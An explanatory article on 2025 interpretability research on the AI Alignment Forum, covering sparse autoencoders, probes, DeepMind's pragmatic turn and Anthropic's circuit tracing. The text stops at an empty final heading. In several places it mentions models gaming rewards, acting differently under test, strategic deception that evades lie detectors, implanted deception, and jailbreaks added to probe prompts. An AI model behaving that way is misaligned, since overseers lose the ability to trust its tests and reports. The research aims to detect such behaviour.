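# Interpretability Research on the AI Alignment Forum in 2025

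## What interpretability researchers were trying to do when 2025 began

Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to explain what a neural network does from its internals, which include the weights, which are learned in training, and the activations, which the network computes anew for every input. Developers design a large language model's training but not the mechanism it produces, so they cannot look up why the model gave a particular answer. This matters for AI safety because a model might pass every behavioural test and still have learned something dangerous. By the end of 2024, much of the field's effort had gone into one tool for studying these internals, the sparse autoencoder (SAE). In 2025, researchers disagreed publicly about how much SAEs, and the broader attempt to explain networks from their internals, could achieve.

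Much of that disagreement took place on the AI Alignment Forum, a moderated site for technical writing on AI alignment that shares its database with the discussion site LessWrong. According to the FAQ page *How do I get started in AI Alignment research?*, vetted members post directly and everyone else goes through review. The forum's interpretability authors include researchers at Anthropic, people outside the large companies, and Google DeepMind's team, which runs a series there called *GDM Mech Interp Progress Updates*.

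### Activations and superposition

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes each token through a series of layers. At every layer it computes a list of numbers for each token, called an activation, which is often thousands of numbers long. One can picture an activation as an arrow in a space with one dimension per number. In layers where the network applies a nonlinear function to each number separately, researchers call the individual entries neurons.

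Some neurons respond to only one concept, but many respond to several unrelated ones, which makes models much harder to interpret. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that fires on academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

The usual explanation is superposition, meaning that a network represents more concepts than it has dimensions. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume et al., 2022) starts from the idea that a network represents a concept as a direction in activation space. A space of *n* dimensions has room for only *n* directions at right angles to each other, but the number of directions that are *almost* at right angles grows exponentially with *n*. A network can use these extra directions, but then when one concept is active, others look slightly active too, which the paper calls interference.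 If most concepts are absent most of the time, they are rarely active together and interference does little harm.

"Toy Models of Superposition" showed the effect in tiny networks that had only two dimensions to represent five features of unequal importance. When the features were usually present, the network represented each of the two most important in its own dimension and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, the network stored four of them as two pairs of opposites. At 90%, it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon.

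Elhage and colleagues called it an open question how far this carries over to large models. The definition has held up, and later theory has quantified how hard it is to undo superposition. According to the review *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a single linear map that recovers every combination of active features needs a layer whose width is nearly quadratic in the number of active features, while methods that exploit sparsity can do this with a width linear in that number.

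### How a sparse autoencoder works

An SAE is a small second network that researchers train on the activations of the model they want to study. It rewrites each activation as a sum of a few entries from a large learned dictionary. The entries are its latents (many authors say "features"), and the hope is that each one corresponds to a single concept. In slightly simplified notation, the version that Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, used has an encoder, a decoder and a loss:

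$$f_i(\mathbf{x}) = \mathrm{ReLU}(\mathbf{e}_i \cdot \mathbf{x} + b_i)$$

$$\hat{\mathbf{x}} = \mathbf{c} + \sum_{i=1}^{F} f_i(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{d}_i$$

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{\mathbf{x}}\Big[\|\mathbf{x}-\hat{\mathbf{x}}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_{i=1}^{F} f_i(\mathbf{x})\,\|\mathbf{d}_i\|\Big]$$

Here **x** is the activation and *F* is the number of latents, normally much larger than the number of entries in **x**. The encoder has a list of weights **e***ᵢ* and a constant *bᵢ* for each latent. ReLU turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged, so the strength of latent *i*, written *fᵢ*, is never negative. The decoder multiplies each strength by that latent's direction **d***ᵢ* and adds the results to a constant vector **c** to produce the reconstruction **x̂**. Double bars denote the length of a vector, and 𝔼 denotes the average over the training activations.

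The first term of the loss is the reconstruction error. The second is the sparsity penalty, which grows with the latents' strengths and is scaled by a coefficient λ that the researcher picks. Without the factor ‖**d***ᵢ*‖, training could reduce the penalty by shrinking the strengths and lengthening the directions, leaving the reconstruction unchanged. Other designs enforce sparsity differently. For instance, a TopK SAE keeps the *k* strongest latents and sets the rest to zero.

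An invented example shows the trade. Take the activation **x** = (3.2, 3.9, 1.2), set **c** to zero, and let the five latents have these directions, all of length 1:

- **d**₁ = (1, 0, 0)
- **d**₂ = (0, 1, 0)
- **d**₃ = (0, 0, 1)
- **d**₄ = (0.6, 0.8, 0)
- **d**₅ = (0, 0.6, 0.8)

Suppose latent 4 stands for "San Francisco" and latent 3 for "this is a question". If the encoder's weights for latent 4 are (0.6, 0.8, 0) and its constant is −0.04, its strength is 1.92 + 3.12 − 0.04 = 5. If latent 3 has strength 1 and the sums for the other three latents are negative, ReLU sets those three to zero, and the reconstruction is 5 × (0.6, 0.8, 0) + 1 × (0, 0, 1) = (3, 4, 1). The error is (0.2, −0.1, 0.2), and its squared length is 0.04 + 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.09.

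With λ = 0.1, the penalty is 0.1 × (5 + 1) = 0.6 and the loss is 0.69. Latents 1, 2 and 3 together could rebuild **x** perfectly, at strengths 3.2, 3.9 and 1.2, but the penalty would bring the loss to 0.83. Training therefore favours using two latents with a small error over using three with no error. With λ = 0.01, it favours three latents, whose loss is 0.083 compared with 0.15 for two. Templeton and colleagues admit that they had no principled way to choose the balance between error and penalty, because they wanted interpretability and the loss is only a proxy for it.

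Templeton and colleagues trained three SAEs, with dictionaries of about 1, 4 and 34 million latents, on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, then one of Anthropic's commercial models. On average, fewer than 300 latents were active on a token, and the reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations. The latents have no labels, so a person or another model has to read the passages on which a latent is active and guess its meaning. The guess can then be tested by forcing the latent on. When the team set a latent for sycophantic praise to five times its highest observed value, Claude extravagantly praised a user who claimed to have invented the phrase "stop and smell the roses".

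### Linear probes and steering vectors

Two older, simpler tools also work with directions in activation space, and much of the 2025 dispute is about whether SAEs improve on them.

To make a linear probe, a researcher picks a concept, such as whether a prompt asks for help with a crime. They collect prompts of both kinds, label them, run them through the model and save each prompt's activations **x**. Then they fit a list of weights **w** and a constant *b*, usually by logistic regression, so that **w** · **x** + *b* is positive for one label and negative for the other. Applying the probe to a new prompt's activations takes one dot product and one addition.

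*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) sets out the well-known limits of probes. A probe can find only a concept that someone has already defined well enough to label. It also detects correlation, so the direction it finds may track the concept without the model using it. Accidental correlations are easy to find in a space with so many dimensions, so a probe needs to be tested on data that differ from its training set.

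A steering vector is used to change a model's behaviour rather than to detect a property. To make one for honesty, for example, a researcher runs honest and dishonest answers to the same questions through the model, averages the activations for each set, and subtracts the dishonest average from the honest one. Adding a multiple of the resulting vector to the activations while the model writes should make it more honest, and subtracting it should make it less honest.

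Templeton and colleagues compared these methods with their latents, but only in a few case studies. They built directions by subtraction, using the same few examples they had used to find a latent. They could not interpret any of the directions from the text that activated it most strongly, and most of the directions failed to steer the model even where the latent succeeded. This is weak evidence against probes, which are normally trained on far more data, and *Scaling Monosemanticity* leaves open whether the latents' advantage matters in practice.

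The better argument for SAEs was that, unlike probes, they don't require researchers to guess the concept in advance. Researchers who studied a model that plays the board game Othello first looked for directions meaning "black piece here" and "white piece here", but the model represented "current player's piece" and "opponent's piece".

### A complete list of concepts, or a useful tool

If an SAE could find every concept in a model, someone could search the list for dangerous ones. The field calls this plan enumerative safety. Elhage and colleagues gave the reasoning in 2022. They wanted grounds for confidence that a model would *never* deliberately deceive or manipulate, which is a claim about everything the model might compute. Someone who can enumerate all the features can begin to argue that certain mechanisms do not exist, and may also find problems that no one had thought to test for.

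The ambition is older than SAEs. In 2019, Chris Olah, who later co-authored the superposition work, led an interpretability team at OpenAI. *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*, another researcher's summary of his thinking posted that year, compares the goal to turning a network back into readable code. The code might be as long as the Linux kernel, but people could understand it and it would be faithful to the model. They could then inspect a system before deployment and start again if it had learned the wrong thing.

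The same experiments are compatible with a weaker hope, that an SAE gives a partial list with mistakes in it but can still help with some job, such as monitoring a known risk or suggesting a hypothesis that other methods can check. The two hopes need different evidence, because a single missing entry can defeat a search meant to rule something out, while a partial tool can miss a great deal and still be useful. But the partial tool has to do its job better than a probe or a well-chosen prompt would.

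### The faults that researchers already knew about

*A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) described **feature absorption** in an SAE for Google's small open model Gemma 2 2B. One latent seemed to mean "starts with S" and fired on most such words, but not on "short". A separate latent for the word "short" fired there instead and also carried the "starts with S" information. The sparsity penalty explains why, since "short" always starts with S and using one active latent to represent both facts incurs a smaller penalty than using two. In an artificial test with four known features, an SAE recovered all of them when they occurred independently. When the researchers made one feature occur only alongside another, the latent for the more general feature stopped firing when both were present.

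Chanin and colleagues found absorption in all of the hundreds of language-model SAEs they tested, and changing the size or sparsity did not eliminate it. No SAE latent matched a linear probe at recognising first letters. The worry for safety work is that a "deception" latent could fire on nearly every example anyone checks but miss one particular kind. Researchers have continued to work on the problem. *SAEBench* (2025), a standard set of tests for SAEs, includes a measure of absorption, and *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) uses the first-letter task to compare a new design with ordinary SAEs.

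SAEs can lack latents for concepts the model knows. Claude 3 Sonnet could name every London borough, but Templeton and colleagues found latents for only about 60% of them in their largest SAE. Concepts that appeared more often in the training text were more likely to have their own latents. They estimated that an SAE would need around a billion working latents to have one for a concept that appears once in a billion tokens. They thought they were probably orders of magnitude short of finding every concept, and that finding them all with existing methods would take much more computing power than training the model had. An SAE's training data also matters. Sharkey and colleagues cite work in which SAEs trained on ordinary text generally lacked good latents for refusing harmful requests, while SAEs trained on chat data had them.

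**Reconstruction error.** Researchers can measure what an SAE leaves out by replacing the model's true activations with the SAE's reconstructions. Sharkey and colleagues report that when a team at OpenAI did this to GPT-4 with a dictionary of 16 million latents, the model predicted text only as well as one trained with 10% of GPT-4's computing power. The error is partly systematic. In *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) used a linear formula to predict about half of the error vector, and over 90% of the variation in its size, from the original activation. Larger SAEs mostly had high error on the same passages as smaller ones. In the middle layers, the part of the error that the formula could not predict stayed roughly constant as the SAEs grew, which suggests that bigger dictionaries alone would not remove it.

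Even a perfect dictionary would describe what a model represents at one layer but not how its weights compute that representation. Researchers later tried to explain this computation with cross-layer transcoders.

### Doubts before 2025

Some critics thought the plan would fail even if the tools worked. Charbel-Raphaël Segerie's August 2023 post *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* calls enumerative safety "doomed from the start", mainly because a feature is neither good nor bad by itself. If part of a network responds to guns, the system may be dangerous, or it may just be able to recognise a gun. He argues that the properties people fear, such as hacking skill or situational awareness, are high-level abilities built from many harmless parts, and that a system could deceive even if no single part looks deceptive.

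Segerie also argued that for almost any safety goal there is a better route than interpretability. He predicted that if DeepMind announced it had caught a model deceiving people, it would have done so mostly through ordinary prompting. SAE research had mostly skipped comparing its methods with prompting. Sharkey and colleagues, most of them interpretability researchers, conceded that fair tests against rival methods on realistic tasks were still uncommon.

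In 2024, Lewis Smith of Google DeepMind's interpretability team raised a different objection on the forum in his essay *the strong feature hypothesis could be wrong*. He accepted that models represent many concepts as directions, but doubted that they represent everything that way or that each direction has a meaning a person could understand in isolation. For example, a program may use a counter to track how often it has repeated a step, and the counter corresponds to nothing in the input or output. A chess player's knowledge of how knights move may be a collection of habits, with no stored rule to find.

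Smith also warned that a longer list of features can describe a model less well. If a model combines three colours with three shapes, six directions describe what it does, but an SAE with spare latents may learn nine, one for each coloured shape, and hide the rule that generates them. He still thought SAEs, which he worked on himself, could be useful even if the strong hypothesis was false. His team tested that weaker claim and published the results in March 2025.

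## Why Google DeepMind's team moved away from sparse autoencoders and full reverse-engineering

By early 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team had spent much of the previous year on SAEs and still could not tell how good they were. Nobody has a list of the concepts a language model really uses, so the team could not check an SAE's dictionary against one. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues therefore ran a practical test, which they reported on the forum in March 2025. They reasoned that if SAEs were ever going to help with a problem as hard as catching a deceptive model, they should already help with an easier task that people outside interpretability care about. An SAE had to perform nearly as well as a well-built simple method on that task, but did not have to beat it.

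### The harmful-intent test

The task was to recognise prompts in which a user asks for help with something harmful. The probes used activations from layer 20 of the chat version of Gemma 2 9B, an open Google model, because they worked most reliably there. The training data combined harmful requests from HarmBench, a public collection, with harmless ones from Alpaca, a set of ordinary instructions. To make the task harder, the team added jailbreaks to some harmful prompts, using text meant to get a model to comply with requests it would normally refuse. It also wrapped some prompts in instructions that made them harmless, such as a request to count the words in the text. The team labelled a harmful prompt as harmful even if its jailbreak worked.

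This gave 4,046 training examples and 1,014 validation examples. Another 3,850 examples from other datasets tested the probes out of distribution. Their disguises included two jailbreaks and two innocent instructions that were not in the training data.

The team expected SAEs to have an advantage on this last set. An ordinary linear probe can rely on accidental differences between the two training collections. The team assumed that harmful intent was a fairly simple combination of concepts such as danger and violence, and that the SAE represented each concept with one latent or a small group of latents. A sparse SAE probe, which uses only a few latents, would then be less able to fit those accidental differences.

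The team scored the probes by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This is the probability that a probe gives a randomly chosen harmful prompt a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. The linear probes scored 1.0 on the training and validation sets and about 0.999 on out-of-distribution data.

Probes on a single SAE latent did much worse and could not even fit the training set. Using five latents closed most of the gap, and with about 20 the probes fitted the training data and did nearly perfectly on new prompts of the same kind. But they transferred distinctly worse to the out-of-distribution set, the opposite of what the team had predicted.

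One possible explanation for the SAEs' poor results was that their training data contained no replies written by the chat model. The team tried training new SAEs on chats and fine-tuning the old ones, with similar results. Fine-tuning closed only about half the gap to the linear probes, although the best single latent came close in some cases. The team also trained linear probes on the SAEs' complete reconstructions of the activations. On familiar kinds of prompt, these lost only about 0.002 AUROC compared with probes on the original activations. Out of distribution, they lost 0.048 with the original SAEs and 0.039 with the fine-tuned ones. The SAEs therefore failed to reconstruct some of the information a probe needs to generalise.

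The SAEs had one success, which was helping the team find a flaw in its data. In an early version of the experiment, one of the latents that best separated harmful from harmless prompts seemed to respond to question marks. The team then found that the harmless prompts included questions, while every harmful prompt was a command, so a probe could have scored well just by detecting questions. The team removed this and other formatting differences before the final comparison. That helped the linear probes too, so the published scores somewhat understate what the SAEs contributed.

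This test is limited evidence against SAEs, because linear probes scored 0.999 and left almost no room to do better. The team also listed several possible explanations for the failure, which have different implications. The SAEs may have learned the relevant concepts badly or missed some of them, which better training might fix. Or harmful intent may not be a simple function of a few concepts in the model, in which case even a perfect SAE would not isolate it. A commenter added that an SAE might have found the *model's* notion of harm, which could differ slightly from the one in the benchmark labels. That would be useful for understanding the model, even though it would hurt the SAE's result on this test. For the team, the practical point was that the SAE, whatever the reason, had failed to find a useful direction that a linear probe found.

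### Two broader tests

In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested whether the result held beyond a single task. They collected 113 yes-or-no classification datasets, on subjects from grammar to whether a headline had made the front page, and worked mainly with Gemma 2 9B. Nanda and Rajamanoharan of the DeepMind team were co-authors, so the two studies are not fully independent.

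Their main method simulates a practitioner choosing from a set of tools. For each dataset, they trained five kinds of ordinary classifier on the activations, picked the one with the best validation score, and recorded its score on held-out test data. Then they added SAE probes to the set and repeated the selection. This procedure helps avoid mistaking luck for a real advantage, which can happen when someone tries many SAEs and reports the best test score. With plenty of balanced data, they selected an SAE probe on 14 of the 113 datasets, and average performance fell slightly. SAE probes gave no meaningful improvement when training examples were scarce or one class was rare. With some labels deliberately wrong, the researchers compared an SAE probe directly with logistic regression and again found no advantage.

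On eight datasets with a shift between training and test data, SAE probes often generalised worse than logistic regression. In one case, this was because a latent for the phrase "living room" did not fire on the French equivalent. It detected the phrase with an AUROC of 0.99 in English, but only 0.64 after the researchers translated the prompts into French. A person reading the latent's English examples would have labelled it "living room" and had no reason to doubt the label.

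Kantamneni and colleagues also showed that a weak baseline can easily make an SAE look better than it is. An earlier Anthropic study had found a slight advantage for SAE probes that used each latent's highest value anywhere in the prompt. When Kantamneni and colleagues copied this design and compared it with ordinary probes that read only the last token, the share of datasets on which the SAE probes did better rose from 2.2% to 19.6%. When they let the ordinary probes learn which tokens to attend to, the share fell to 8.7%.

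The same thing partly happened when the researchers looked for faults in data. An SAE latent led them to mislabelled sentences in a well-known grammar dataset, and they later found that logistic regression could reveal the errors too. But the single latent was considerably more accurate than logistic regression on the mislabelled sentences. The researchers also concede that probing is only a proxy for general usefulness, and that even a model's "true" concepts might give probes only a mild advantage.

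A third study tested the scores researchers had used to judge SAEs. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, a paper at the machine-learning conference ICML 2026, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues first generated 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space and mixed about 20 of them into each artificial activation, so they knew which directions an SAE should find. They then trained SAEs with the correct number of latents and the correct sparsity. When some directions were much rarer than others, as in real models, all four SAE designs explained about 71% of the variance, but three of them recovered only 7–9% of the true directions, almost all of them common ones. The fourth, TopK, recovered 43%. When every direction was equally common, TopK recovered 99.9%, while one of the other designs found only three of the 3,200. A good reconstruction score is therefore weak evidence that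 an SAE has found the right concepts, and the design matters a great deal.

For real models there is no answer key, so the researchers built SAEs that could not learn properly and checked whether the usual tests noticed. One version kept the latents' output directions at their random starting values. Another did this to the encoder weights, which determine when each latent fires. A third let the output directions move, but only a limited distance from their random starting points. Across the tests, the paper's headline scores for these baselines were close to those of normal SAEs:

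| Test | Normal SAE | Random baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Share of variance explained | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Accuracy of written descriptions of latents | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Detecting a concept from one latent | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Changing one fact without changing others | 0.72 | 0.73 |

The match was less complete than it looks in the table. The reconstruction score of 0.79 belongs to the third version. The fully fixed versions scored only 0.58 and 0.60, and were also clearly worse at editing facts. The third version is less random than it sounds, because its directions could turn by up to 37 degrees. A random direction in a large space starts almost at right angles to any given concept, so a turn of that size can raise its cosine similarity to the concept from about 0 to 0.6. The most damaging result is for detecting concepts, where an SAE with completely fixed random directions and a normal SAE both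 scored 0.70 at one sparsity setting. With tens of thousands of latents, some will line up with a concept by chance. Korznikov and colleagues present these results as a criticism of how the field evaluates SAEs, not as a verdict on SAEs themselves.

### What the team dropped, and what its critics disputed

In March 2025, Smith and colleagues announced that they were deprioritising research on understanding and improving SAEs themselves, at least for now. They thought the field had somewhat over-invested in SAEs and doubted that these or related methods such as transcoders would transform interpretability soon, if ever. They planned instead to compare models before and after training, study models with deliberately implanted deception, and interpret models that reason at length before answering.

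The team still recommended SAEs for exploring puzzling model behaviour and for finding accidental patterns in datasets, and thought others should keep working on their known faults. It wanted less work that improved the trade-off between sparsity and reconstruction for its own sake. Nanda, who leads the team, said in a later talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (2025), that SAEs are good at suggesting hypotheses when researchers don't know what is going on, but do worse than probes and steering vectors when researchers already know which concept they want. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation that runs a podcast, he called himself "a big convert to probes".

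Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher at Anthropic, thought the team had drawn the wrong lesson from its experiment. In an exchange on X that he copied to the forum, he argued that even an SAE that split activations perfectly into understandable concepts might not produce probes that generalise much better. He thought the experiment instead tested whether classifiers generalise better when they depend on only a few sensible concepts. If they don't, he argued, the failure counts against interpretability in general, in a setting where he had seen little reason to expect it to help. He also did not count the winning linear probe as interpretability, because people could use the direction it found without understanding it.

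Nanda replied that this test was not his only reason for changing his mind. Attempts to use SAEs for other difficult probing tasks and for removing knowledge from models had also failed, and the list of known faults, such as absorption and missing latents, kept growing. The few successes seemed contrived or were limited to discovery. He argued that if SAEs were as good as people had hoped, it should not be so hard to find uses for them. He also thought the size of the gap mattered, and would have been content with an SAE probe that was slightly worse.

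Marks accepted much of this, but said that some of it should lower confidence in interpretability as a whole. Arthur Conmy, who co-wrote the March post, said his confidence in the wider field had fallen. So the two sides agreed more about the evidence than about where interpretability might still be useful. Marks saw most of its value in cases where nobody can collect data that distinguishes a good mechanism from a bad one. For example, a model that reports what it believes and a model that reports what its user believes may give the same answers to every question people can grade.

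Marks's own team had tried something similar with a classifier that guessed people's professions from their biographies and had learned to rely on gender. The team used SAE latents to remove the gender information without any examples labelled by gender. Marks conceded that deleting gendered words had since proved to work well on this task, which made it weaker evidence than he had thought. Another participant doubted that the problem would arise often if researchers put as much effort into collecting data as into interpretability. The harmful-intent test cannot settle this because it supplied thousands of labelled examples, and Marks expected SAEs to add least when such labels were available.

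### The pragmatic vision

In December 2025, Google DeepMind's team went further, saying in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had given up complete reverse-engineering as its goal and now worked directly on problems that matter for making artificial general intelligence (AGI) go well. AGI is AI with roughly human-level abilities in all areas.

A project under the new approach starts from a "North Star", an intermediate goal that would help make future AI safer. Because future systems do not exist yet, the researchers also need a proxy task that they can measure on today's models. Success on a good proxy task should convince them that they are closer to the North Star. For Helena Casademunt and Caden Juang, whose project the team supervised, the North Star was to control what a model learns when its training data contain a misleading cue that nobody can realistically remove.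 Their proxy task was to train a model on data in which every example contained such a cue, and to keep it from learning the cue without changing the data. After several failures, they succeeded by removing the directions for unwanted concepts from the model's activations during training.

The team argues that researchers should try the simplest methods first, including prompting and reading the model's chain of thought, and develop more elaborate ones only when those fail. It cites Anthropic's work on a model that recognised its safety tests, where a steering vector made from one pair of prompts worked and sparse autoencoders did no better.

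The team still does exploratory research, but aims to find out within about two weeks whether a direction is promising, and then looks for a proxy task to check what it has learned. Constantin Venhoff and Iván Arcuschin, also supervised by the team, began by comparing a reasoning model's word-by-word predictions with those of the older model it was trained from. The large differences were concentrated at the start of certain sentences, such as ones beginning with "Wait", where the reasoning model went back to reconsider. They guessed that the older model could already backtrack but couldn't identify when to do it. To check, they generated the text with the older model and used the reasoning model only to determine when to backtrack, which recovered a substantial part of the reasoning model's performance.

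### Why the team changed course

The team moved away from these methods partly out of disappointment. Google DeepMind said that its SAE work in 2024 would have gone faster if it had measured progress by practical tasks instead of reconstruction error. A perfect reconstruction would be very useful, but nobody knew how useful a slightly smaller error was, and the errors showed no sign of disappearing. Another obstacle was self-repair, in which other parts of a network compensate for a part that researchers have disabled, so the experiment misleads them about what that part does.

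Newer models made full reverse-engineering even harder. In the companion post, *How Can Interpretability Researchers Help AGI Go Well?*, Google DeepMind estimated that a model with about 50 layers can perform around 100 sequential steps of computation while producing one token, and around 100,000 over a 1,000-token chain of thought. Most existing methods explain a single token and treat everything before it as given. If the model copied its final answer from an earlier line of its reasoning, explaining the last token would show only that the answer was copied, not how the model reached it.

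The same models also showed behaviour that researchers had previously only theorised about, such as gaming a task's reward or acting differently under test, which gave the team real examples to study. The team also gave substantial weight to AGI arriving within two to five years, and wanted its work to be useful in that time. It thought interpretability's successes so far had come from partial understanding. The companion post calls the field good at qualitative insight but "weak at being complete or precise", and therefore proposes tasks that do not need completeness, such as establishing whether a model that has done something harmful was scheming or confused. The team admits that this is an easier problem, and that solving it would not show what to do about a model that seems aligned but might be deceptive.

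A proxy can stop tracking the thing it stands for once people optimise for it. The team gives the example of a lie detector that catches only models that openly write down their intention to lie. It would do very well on a benchmark of such cases but miss real strategic deception. Researchers therefore need to keep testing their proxies on different data and replace them when they fail. Some evidence also favoured SAEs. In one study the team cites, SAEs did better than other methods at detecting personal information, although not on purely English data.

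Google DeepMind's team still wanted ambitious reverse-engineering to continue as one approach among several, and allowed that undirected science might produce more of the biggest breakthroughs. It cites Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic as an example of a different style. Lindsey's team uses objective tasks mainly as a final check and is wary of focusing on them earlier. Researchers on one project he supervised explored for a month or two without a clear goal before they found something useful. DeepMind's team thinks this works because Lindsey's team has unusually good judgement and early access to new models, where there is more to discover. That may be right, but then the two-week rule is advice for researchers without those advantages, and no one has tested it against open-ended exploration.

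### Ngo's objection and Shah's reply

Leo Gao of OpenAI defended the aim of full understanding, while the AI safety researcher Richard Ngo objected to how the DeepMind team chose its work. In the comments under the team's post, Ngo argued that asking in advance how research will have an impact, and whether it will pay off within ten years, steers people away from important science. He gave the examples of Newton and Darwin, who could not have predicted how their theories would change the world, least of all before they had thought of them. He worried that much of AI safety had stopped trying for that kind of understanding, and that pragmatic interpretability was a step in the same direction.

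Rohin Shah, a Google DeepMind safety researcher and co-author of the March post, replied that many people believe incremental work can substantially reduce the risk. He thinks the vast majority of progress in the world happens this way. He said that monitoring a model's chain of thought and interpreting reasoning models could prevent a catastrophe, even if nobody could know beforehand that this work would be enough.

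That last condition was central to the disagreement. Ngo clarified that he did not think everyone would die without a deep theory of intelligence, but he wanted methods whose success people could recognise in advance, and thought that relying on engineering alone meant relying on luck. He regarded mechanistic interpretability as one of only two robustly good areas of AI safety, and was unsure whether much of the rest helped or harmed. Shah agreed that any particular line of work might backfire, but thought that incremental work taken together reduced the expected risk substantially. The examples of Newton and Darwin do not settle the disagreement, because they are cases where curiosity succeeded, and researchers choosing a project cannot know in advance which ideas will succeed.

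## The case for full understanding, and whether it could reveal a deceptive AI

While Google DeepMind's team was losing confidence in SAEs, Anthropic's interpretability team was using a related tool to study how a model gets from one concept to the next, a question SAEs leave open. It published two papers in March 2025. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) describes the method, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) applies it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, Anthropic's small commercial model at the time.

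### How circuit tracing works

Today's language models alternate between two kinds of layer. Attention layers move information from one token to another, and multi-layer perceptron (MLP) layers use many neurons to process the information at each token. Both add their results to a running total called the residual stream.

The researchers first train a cross-layer transcoder to stand in for the MLP layers. An SAE reconstructs the same activation it reads, whereas a transcoder reads what goes into an MLP layer and predicts what comes out, so it imitates a computation. "Cross-layer" means that a latent reading at one layer can contribute to the output of that layer's MLP and of every later one:

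$$\mathbf{a}^{\ell} = \mathrm{JumpReLU}\left(W_{enc}^{\ell}\,\mathbf{x}^{\ell}\right)$$

$$\hat{\mathbf{y}}^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W_{dec}^{\ell' \to \ell}\,\mathbf{a}^{\ell'}$$

Here ℓ is the layer number, **x** is the residual stream, **a** holds the strengths of the latents, **ŷ** is the predicted MLP output, and the two *W*s are learned weights. JumpReLU sets a latent to zero unless its input exceeds a threshold. As with an SAE, training minimises the prediction error plus a sparsity penalty. The largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million latents.

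Replacing the MLPs with the transcoder makes the model partly readable, but errors build up from layer to layer. In an 18-layer test model, the best replacement predicted the same next token as the original on only 50% of prompts. The test used only prompts that the original completed correctly with less than 80% confidence, which excluded the easy ones.

The researchers therefore correct the copy for one prompt at a time. They run the original model on the prompt, record its attention patterns (which determine how much each token draws on the others) and the factors it uses to normalise activations, and freeze both at those values in the copy. Then they add an error term at each layer and token to make up for the transcoder's mistakes. The copy now produces exactly the same output as the original on that prompt.

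Freezing also makes the direct effect of one latent on another linear. The influence of a source *s* on a target *t* is the source's strength times a fixed weight, and the target's total input is the sum of these influences:

$$h_t = \sum_{s} a_s\, w_{s \to t}$$

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a "say Austin" latent receives 2 × 1.5 = 3 from a "Texas" latent, 1 × 2 = 2 from a "say a capital" latent, and −0.5 from an error term. Its total input is 4.5, and "Texas" is the largest contributor.

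An attribution graph shows every such influence and can have millions of links even for a short prompt. A pruning algorithm keeps the parts that matter most for the output. It typically removes nine tenths of the nodes, and the smaller graph explains about 20% less of the behaviour. Hundreds of nodes may remain, so the researchers group latents with similar roles by hand.

The copy could still compute the right output in a different way from the original model. The last step is therefore to suppress or strengthen a group of latents in the original model and check whether the effects match the graph's predictions.

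### Dallas, Texas, Austin

Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", and it answered "Austin". The model could have memorised a similar sentence or worked out the state first. The graph contained a path from "Dallas" to "Texas", which combined with "say a capital" to promote "say Austin". It also contained a direct link from "Dallas" to "Austin", so a shortcut operated alongside the two-step route.

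Suppressing the "Dallas" latents weakened "Texas" but left "say a capital" largely unchanged, and the model named other state capitals. The researchers also ran the prompt with Oakland in place of Dallas to identify the latents that represented California. When they suppressed "Texas" and activated "California" on the original Dallas prompt, the model answered "Sacramento".

The researchers also used the method to find planning in rhymed poems. After the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", latents for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model wrote any of the second line. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" latent, the model wrote a different line that ended naturally in "habit". They found such latents in about half the poems they examined. In the others, the transcoder may have missed them, or the model may not have planned.

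Lindsey and colleagues say many of their results surprised them. Their main argument for such tools is that researchers do not have to guess the right hypothesis first, an argument others had already made for SAEs.

The published examples are successes. The team estimates that the graphs gave satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts it tried, and even then captured only a small part of the mechanism. Because the attention patterns are frozen, a graph can show that information moved from one token to another but not why. Error terms have no inputs in the graph, so an explanation can't be traced back past one.

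The intervention procedure holds the altered layers at chosen values, which guarantees some of the agreement with the graph. So Lindsey and colleagues put most weight on changes in the model's actual answers, such as the switch to "Sacramento".

They warn that the method could easily miss the computation that matters for safety, and that finding nothing wrong with a model would be only very modest evidence that the model was safe.

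### Amodei's case

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, was more optimistic in *The Urgency of Interpretability*, an essay from April 2025. He argued that a model's behaviour is unreliable evidence about deception, because deception is what the tester is trying to detect. He compared relying on it to asking someone whether they are a terrorist. He said the debate about deceptive and power-seeking AI was stuck on theoretical arguments because nobody could catch a model thinking such thoughts.

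He wanted an "MRI for AI", a scan very likely to find a wide range of problems, including tendencies to lie or seek power and vulnerability to jailbreaks. Developers would scan a model, train it further to fix the problems, and scan it again. As early evidence, he cited circuit tracing and an exercise in which teams looked for a flaw that colleagues had planted in a model.

Amodei would "bet strongly" on interpretability reaching this point within five to ten years, and Anthropic's goal was to detect most model problems reliably by 2027. But he thought AI equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive as soon as 2026 or 2027. By his own estimates, the scan could easily come too late. He called for more interpretability research, laws that make companies disclose their safety practices, and controls on chip exports to China. He hoped the controls would give democracies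 a lead of a year or two, and that they could use part of it to work on interpretability.

### Nanda's reply

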